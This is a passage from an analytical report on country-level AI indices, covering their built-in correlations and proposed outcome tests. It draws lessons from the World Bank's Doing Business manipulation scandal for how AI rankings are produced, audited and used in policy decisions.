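Mandon finds that countries with a history of open trade have higher AI preparedness, but he warns readers to interpret this cautiously because the IMF's preparedness index includes trade openness. Similar overlap would inflate the index's correlation with Microsoft's estimates of AI use. Microsoft adjusts those estimates for access to computers, and the index includes internet users and broadband connections, so the two would probably correlate even without any data on AI.

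GIRAI has this problem because its score includes measures of democracy and peace. In the raw score that Adeleke and colleagues calculate, two V-Dem measures make up 4% and the Global Peace Index 1.2%. A researcher who used GIRAI to test whether democratic or peaceful states govern AI better would therefore be partly comparing democracy and peace with themselves.

If the rest of GIRAI's score is unrelated to democracy and has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the V-Dem measures move together with a standard deviation of 25, the built-in correlation between GIRAI and democracy would be only about 0.07. GIRAI also includes the rule of law, labour rights and access to public information, which make up another 8% of the score and tend to be better in democracies. If these moved in step with the V-Dem measures, the built-in correlation would be about 0.20. That could create a weak relationship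 where none exists, but a strong one would need another explanation.

Researchers can avoid the V-Dem and peace data by using only GIRAI's scores for government policy. But democratic governments usually publish more of their policies, so they could still appear to govern AI better than equally active governments that publish less. Correcting this would take a separate check on how many policies GIRAI's researchers missed in each kind of country, because removing indicators from the formula can't fix it.

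### An outcome test for each concept

The outcome used to test an index should depend on what the index claims to measure. For AI capability, researchers could measure how many months each country's best model is behind the best in the world. If the leading South Korean model at the end of 2027 did as well on a test as the world's best model had done in March 2027, the lag would be nine months. The researchers would measure the lags using tests that did not exist when the index makers calculated their capability scores, then compare the lags with the scores published a year earlier. To pass, an index would have to predict the lags better than the size of each economy does. It should also beat a forecast that every country's lag will stay the same. Most countries would have no model to test, so the result would apply only to the few dozen that do.

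An index of state surveillance needs evidence that does not depend on each country having a free press. Leaks from suppliers sometimes provide it. In 2015 hackers published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and exposed customers in dozens of countries. Suppose a similar leak from a facial recognition company showed that 20 democracies and 20 autocracies had bought its systems before an index was compiled. If the index had listed 16 of the democracies and 8 of the autocracies before the leak, its detection rates would be 80% and 40%, and researchers could use those rates to correct its comparison of the two groups. One company's customers may not be typical, so the test would be much stronger with leaks from several suppliers.

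For safety readiness, index makers could borrow an idea from a study of government efficiency. Alberto Chong, Andrei Shleifer and two other economists posted ten letters to invented business addresses in each of 159 countries and timed how long they took to return. About 60% came back, after more than six months on average. The study, published in 2014, measured efficiency without relying on countries' laws or anyone's opinions.

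An AI version would have to avoid false alarms, so researchers could agree with each government that a test would arrive sometime during the year, without giving the date. They would then send every national authority the same report of a simulated fault in a widely used AI system and record how many hours it took a qualified official to confirm the fault and order a simulated shutdown. If a readiness index is accurate, countries with high scores should respond faster than equally rich countries with low scores. Governments that expect to do badly would be the most likely to refuse, so the researchers should publish the refusals and check whether those countries had low readiness scores.

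## How rankings change behaviour, and rules for producing and using them

Some governments change their policies in response to their rank. This can be useful, since a poor rank may prompt a slow ministry to hire the inspectors it lacks. But the ministry may instead find a way to raise its score without hiring anyone, which makes the ranking less accurate.

### How a rank puts pressure on a government

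In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons describe three ways a published rank can change policy. Opposition parties and campaigners can use a poor rank against the government at home. The officials in charge of the policy may want to protect their professional reputations before the next edition. Investors, lenders and donors may also react, so a country can lose money even if the ranking's producer has none to give or withhold.

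Some aid agencies write scores into their rules. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency, used 17 indicators from Freedom House and other producers, and favoured countries that scored above the median. This makes a country's eligibility depend on how its competitors score. If a country stays at 55 points while the median rises from 50 to 60, it falls into the lower half.

Kelley and Simmons tested their argument on the *Trafficking in Persons Report*, in which the US State Department grades other countries' efforts against human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them and when the State Department put them on a watch list. The threat of losing aid may explain part of this, because the US government can withhold some aid from countries with the lowest grade. Passing a law also doesn't show that a country enforces it.

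In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested experimentally whether investors respond to a rank itself or only to the conditions behind it. They told 150 investment professionals in the United States about an unnamed emerging economy with 7% growth, 6% inflation, 10% unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. One group learned nothing else. A second group also learned that the country ranked 30th in the World Bank's Doing Business index, and a third that it ranked 130th. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to recommend investing there.

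| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Ranked 30th, compared with 130th | 1.13 points higher |
| No rank given, compared with 130th | 0.98 points higher |
| Ranked 30th, compared with no rank given | 0.15 points higher, which could easily be chance |

A poor rank put investors off, but a good one hardly attracted them. When Doshi and colleagues adjusted for things like the investors' jobs and experience, the effect of a good rank fell to 0.59 points and could have been chance. The participants had only four other facts to go on, so they probably gave the rank more weight than they would in a real decision. Repeating the experiment with an AI readiness rank would be cheap and would show whether ministers are right to worry about theirs.

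### Real reform and reform for the score

The World Bank began ranking countries in Doing Business because it wanted governments to compete. Its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win", and many governments did try to climb the rankings. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. In half of these countries, officials had publicly committed to a target rank. Russia wanted to climb from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia from 109th to 40th.

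Countries did simplify their rules during these years. The share requiring fewer than six procedures to start a business rose from 13% in 2002 to half by 2014. Some of this would have happened anyway, so Doshi and colleagues tested whether progress sped up after the first full ranking in 2006. After allowing for the existing trend, they found weak evidence of an immediate fall of about 2% in the number of procedures and 5% in the cost. They found no clear change in waiting times or in the minimum capital a new company needed. The test may understate the effect, because the Bank had published the data and lists of the best and worst performers before 2006.

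More than 50 governments had committees that used the index to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014, countries with such a committee made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places. Countries with committees also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the rest. The committees may have picked more important reforms, or those that earned the most points for the least effort. Doshi and colleagues favour the view that governments acted strategically, but they don't judge whether the reforms were good ones.

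The evidence on results is less encouraging. Rules on paper often differed from practice, and some firms got construction permits faster in countries that ranked lower for their permit rules. *Doing Business*, an outside review for the Bank (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), cites a study of a decade of reforms meant to help very small firms register. Most of the reforms increased the number of registered firms only modestly, if at all. Alfaro and colleagues also heard that some governments had resisted sound advice from the Bank's own experts because following it would have lowered their score.

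The case for ranking countries is much stronger for indicators of performance than for indicators of documents, because preparing for a test does no harm when it tests the task a government actually needs to do. A government that practises shutting down a faulty AI system because an index will time it gets better at doing so, whereas one that publishes an AI strategy because an index counts strategies may gain only the points.

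### How Doing Business ended

In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining that their rank of 78th in Doing Business did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, because similar countries had improved more. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened next. The law firm WilmerHale wrote it for the Bank after interviewing more than three dozen current and former Bank employees.

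Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the Doing Business team what would happen if it added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team next considered scoring China on the better of its two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of their average, but that would have raised other countries too. Finally, a few of the team's leaders looked for entries that they could plausibly change without affecting other countries. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, on which experts disagreed. They changed three entries, which raised China's score by nearly one point and returned the country to 78th place.

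The 2020 edition had further irregularities:

| Country | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Gave an extra point for legal rights and shortened the time needed to comply with a tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| United Arab Emirates | Made a matching change for a similar tax | No change in overall rank |
| Azerbaijan | Left out three reforms | Lost nearly two points and its place among the most improved |

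Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from Kim's staff, Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov led to the changes for China. They found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. They attributed the 2020 changes to Djankov, a founder of the index who by then supervised the team. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition. He defended the decision on Azerbaijan, saying he suspected that its government had interfered with the people who supplied the data. Georgieva, whose remark about India set off the dispute at Davos, now heads the IMF. She told Devex, in *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*, that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in her post, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

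The irregularities involved more than one person and more than one country. For the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so. They had not reported it because they feared retaliation. The normal checks were also too weak, since five of the nine irregular changes had passed the team's three-stage review. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that these events proved him right to worry that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

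The outside review, as quoted by BusinessWorld, reported "multiple cases" in which governments had also pressured the lawyers, accountants and other professionals outside the Bank who answered the questionnaires. The Bank also had a financial conflict of interest, because it sold governments advice on how to improve the conditions it was scoring. Saudi Arabia was a major client. Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can look like payments for better ranks.

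According to a draft evaluation that Alfaro and colleagues cite, the World Bank used Doing Business to justify lending, set objectives or monitor progress in 681 projects worth $15.5 billion. Alfaro and colleagues recommended that the Bank keep collecting the data but drop the total score and the ranking, because they thought these invited interference. On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) ended the report altogether.

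The successor to Doing Business, Business Ready (B-READY), first came out in 2024. It gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice, and it has no overall ranking. It surveys firms as well as experts, so it also covers what happens in practice, which critics said Doing Business lacked. Machen and colleagues had found that Doing Business staff could not point to written rules when managers ordered late changes. B-READY has written rules. For example, the World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) sets out which units collect the data and has a chapter on conflicts of interest and ethics.

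Reviewers for the World Bank's *B-READY 2025* also reran its calculations, which takes a computer about 35 minutes. Outsiders can download some of the data but need permission for the rest. The reviewers published a digital fingerprint of each file, so anyone who obtains the restricted data can check that nobody has altered it since. This is an improvement, but a fingerprint can't show whether somebody changed an entry before the reviewers received the file. Newspapers can still build their own league tables from the separate scores.

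### Do governments game AI rankings?

Some governments set targets for their AI rank. Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI aims for the top 15 countries in AI and the top 10 in an open data index, according to Levy Yeyati. Vietnam's 2021 AI strategy aims for the world's top 50 by 2030. Chatham House wrote in 2023 that many states had made rising in the rankings a matter of policy, though it named none. These targets show that governments care about ranks, but a government can pursue such a target through useful work.

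Levy Yeyati goes further and argues that governments "invest for the index" by funding strategies, patents and showcase institutions instead of what their citizens need. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which created prominent AI ministries and recruited foreign experts partly, he believes, to climb the innovation rankings. But the Emirates also want an economy that depends less on oil, which would explain the same decisions. Several Latin American governments have published AI strategies in English with almost no budget to carry them out. Levy Yeyati thinks they wanted index makers to notice them, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. A strategy in English can also be meant for investors.

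Under GIRAI's rules, a binding law on one policy topic can add about two points to a country's raw score even if nobody enforces it. This gives governments an incentive to pass laws, which they can do much faster than they can train inspectors. Quoting a more flattering index, as India's technology ministry did in parliament, takes even less effort.

To confirm Levy Yeyati's argument, researchers would have to show that governments do more of what an index counts without doing more of what it is meant to encourage. Suppose an index of 60 countries starts to count laws on reporting AI incidents, and another 60 similar countries are not in the index.

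| Change over three years | Countries in the index | Similar countries outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a reporting law | 10% to 40% | 10% to 25% |
| Share with staff who handle the reports | 5% to 15% | 5% to 15% |

The index would seem to have prompted laws in an extra 15% of countries but no extra staff, as we would expect if governments were investing to improve their scores. If the share with staff had also risen faster in the ranked countries, the index would have prompted real reform. Researchers would need to check that the two groups of countries had followed parallel trends beforehand. Minutes showing that a government committee chose its policies from a list of indicators would be more direct evidence of investing for the index, as would a government's sudden loss of interest in a policy once the index dropped the related indicator.

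### What producers stand to gain

Microsoft sells AI products and also ranks economies by how many people use such products, whether or not the products benefit them. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company there. Other sources also show very high use in the Emirates, so its first place is not evidence of bias, but readers should be able to see the investment beside the ranking.

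Other companies have similar interests. Google and the staffing company Adecco produced the 2020 edition of a global talent ranking with the business school INSEAD. Erkkilä found that such rankings frame AI policy as a competition for talent. That framing suits both a staffing company and a company that would rather avoid regulation, even if neither changed any figures.

Consultancies can have the same conflict of interest as the World Bank. Oxford Insights ranks governments on AI readiness and also advises governments on AI. A ministry whose country has just dropped ten places is a likely customer, and if the country then climbs, the consultancy can advertise its success. This conflict is a reason for safeguards, but it does not imply that Oxford Insights has changed any scores. The firm could publish a list of its government clients beside the ranking and separate the staff who score countries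 from those who sell advice.

State institutes rank their own governments. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, working with Peking University, produced the Chinese innovation index of July 2026, which placed China second to the United States. 刘 reports that the gap between the two countries has narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. The institute probably isn't just trying to flatter its government, since it has placed China second for six years in a row and acknowledges that China has less computing power for AI and that the gap in venture capital has grown.

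The narrowing gap is harder to judge than the rank. China caught up by more than ten points on several indicators, including AI patents per person and activity in open-source projects. A different selection of indicators, with more weight on private investment, might show the gap growing. Outsiders could test this if they had the scores for all 41 indicators in every year. The institute could also have an interest in showing either a narrower or a wider gap, since a government may want proof that its policies work or a reason to spend more.

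One check for home bias is to compare the rank a producer gives its own country with the ranks from producers elsewhere. The Chinese innovation index passes because it ranks China second, as do Stanford and Tortoise. The AGILE Index, from another group of Chinese institutes, does less well. In Levy Yeyati's figures, it ranks China first for AI governance with 70.1 points, ahead of the United States with 69.9, while GIRAI now ranks China 42nd. The difference may not be due to bias, because AGILE counts the development of AI as well as its governance. But China's lead in AGILE is only 0.2 points, so almost any change in the weights could reverse the top two. The same check should be applied to American producers, and Stanford passes because the Chinese innovation index also ranks the United States first.

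### Rules for producers

Most of the failures at Doing Business would have been harder to hide under five rules that an AI index could adopt now.

| Rule | What the producer does | Failure at Doing Business that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | Publishes each entry with its source, and the code that turns entries into scores | Outsiders could not reproduce the scores in full |
| Versioned methods | Fixes the method before seeing the results, and logs every later change with a reason and a name | A manager brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score |
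| Outside audit | Lets independent people recheck entries against the original evidence | Staff changed entries and then passed them through internal review |
| Right to correct facts but not scores | Accepts documents from governments and publishes every request | Officials lobbied senior managers about ranks |
| Disclosed funding | Lists its funders, and its clients among the countries it ranks | The Bank sold advice to countries it scored |

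Open data alone would not have exposed the changes for China. The Bank would have published the altered entries, and anyone who repeated the calculation would have found China in 78th place. An audit that tests only weights and formulas would also miss altered data.

Auditors need to see what changed and when. Doing Business used about 490,000 data points a year. If auditors had rechecked a random 1% of them, they would have had only about a 9% chance of picking at least one of the nine irregular changes. But all nine were among the 112 changes the team made to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after circulating the drafts within the World Bank. Rechecking 30 of those 112 at random would have given a 95% chance of picking at least one irregular change, and checking them all would not have taken long. For an AI index with a small budget, a log of late changes is probably worth more than a large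 general audit.

A government's right to correct facts should not extend to how those facts are scored. It should be able to show that its regulator has twelve AI inspectors when the index has recorded none, but not to argue that twelve inspectors deserve 80 points instead of 60. The producer can therefore send each government the evidence it has collected, without the scores or the rank. Some disputes will be about how to interpret the evidence, as with the Chinese law on secured loans. People outside the project could settle those without knowing how the answer affects any country's rank, and the producer should then apply their interpretation to every country with a similar law.

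Corrections can also introduce bias. Suppose researchers make ten mistakes about a country, five that raise its score and five that lower it. The government will report the five that hurt it and keep quiet about the rest, so its score ends up too high even though every correction was accurate. Governments with large staffs will do this more thoroughly than poor ones. The producer can limit the problem by rechecking a random sample of other entries whenever a government asks for a correction.

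Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The World Bank had already stopped Doing Business staff from giving advice on the indicators they scored, but several told Machen and colleagues that such conflicts were impossible to avoid. A stricter rule would bar producers from selling ranked governments advice on improving their scores. Some producers would lose income, and a small organisation might have to give up its index unless a foundation or university paid for it.

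Producers must also protect the people who supply and score the data. Alfaro and colleagues recommended publishing individual answers without names, so that outsiders could repeat the analysis without exposing anyone to pressure. When very few people know a subject, the producer should show the individual answers only to auditors. Staff, particularly those on short contracts, need someone outside the project to whom they can report pressure. At Doing Business, some staff feared that if they complained they would lose their jobs, and with their jobs the right to stay in the United States.

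### Alternatives to a single ranking

Publishing separate scores without a total, as B-READY does, makes it less rewarding to manipulate one entry, because no overall rank depends on it. But dropping the total may also reduce pressure for reform. Doshi and colleagues argue that a simple comparison attracts journalists and voters in a way that raw data can't.

Broad classes are a compromise, and the trafficking report suggests that they can put pressure on governments without exact ranks. Countries responded to its grades and watch list. But classes need the same safeguards as ranks, because the stakes are high for countries near a boundary. Reuters reported in 2015 that senior American diplomats had overruled the State Department's own trafficking analysts on 14 of 17 disputed grades.

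Levy Yeyati would replace the league table with an adaptive scorecard, which he calls the Adaptive AI Readiness Index in one version of his paper and the Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard in the later one. Every country would be assessed on the same foundations, such as digital infrastructure and the quality of its institutions. Each government would then choose further modules to match its priorities:

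- innovation, such as research and start-ups
- economic transformation, such as the use of AI across industries
- social resilience, including workers' ability to adapt
- development, including AI for rural areas and informal businesses

The scorecard would also cover how well a country learns from its policies and copes with crises. Governments, companies and civil society would set the weights together, and the result would show how far a country is from its own goals. Levy Yeyati expects countries to invest less just to improve their ranking, because none has to overtake another. He also wants the scorecard to be voluntary and to have no effect on loans or aid. He proposes a 12-month pilot in Latin America, led by regional development institutions.

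This scorecard would suit a government that wants to plan its own policy, but it would also give governments new ways to look good. A government could choose the modules it already does well in, or set itself goals it has almost reached. A country that aims for 40 inspectors and has 38 would seem to be doing better than one that aims for 200 and has 120. Levy Yeyati also keeps a composite index for comparing countries, and newspapers would probably report that instead of the scorecard. The scorecard would work better if every government had to include a fixed set of safety modules, such as incident reporting and the power to halt a system.

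If AI indices scored capability, readiness, deployment and safety readiness separately, and sorted countries into a few broad classes on each, they would lose little information and keep most of the pressure on governments to compete. A government whose country moved up a class would also know what it had improved.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

Some decisions depend on things that no country score measures, so no format suits every use. In January 2025 the American government sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced AI chips, and it withdrew the scheme that May. A country's group is weak evidence of whether a particular buyer will pass the chips on to someone else. To judge that, officials need to know the buyer's owners and record, and they need some way to check where the chips end up.

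A treaty body likewise has to establish whether a state has kept a specific promise. If the treaty requires governments to report serious AI incidents within 15 days, inspectors need the dates of the incidents and of the reports. A state's governance score would not show whether it met that deadline, since even a state that scores 90 could have reported late.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | What a country index can add |
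|---|---|---|
| Aid for AI safety and oversight | Staff, budgets and performance for each capacity, and whether the government would use the help | Separate scores that show where to look first; an overall rank could send money to the wrong place |
| Aid that depends on a minimum standard | A fixed threshold for each essential capacity, with a margin for error and a right to correct facts | A first check, with a closer review of countries near the threshold |
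| Export controls on AI chips | The buyer's owners, the intended use, past diversion and the location of the chips | Background on a country's total computing power |
| Export controls on surveillance technology | The agency that will use it, its record, and whether courts can stop abuse | Documented cases of misuse; a blank entry means "unknown" |
| Treaty monitoring | Inspections, declarations and records for each obligation | Hints about where to inspect, but no proof that a state complied or cheated |
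| Planning national AI policy | Trends in the country's own indicators, measured the same way each year | Comparison with similar countries, one concept at a time |
| Private investment | Electricity, skills, regulation and demand in the industry concerned | A rough first list of countries to examine |
| Public debate about a government's record | Broad classes, rank intervals and the evidence behind them | A reason to ask ministers questions, provided the reports name the concept that the index measures |
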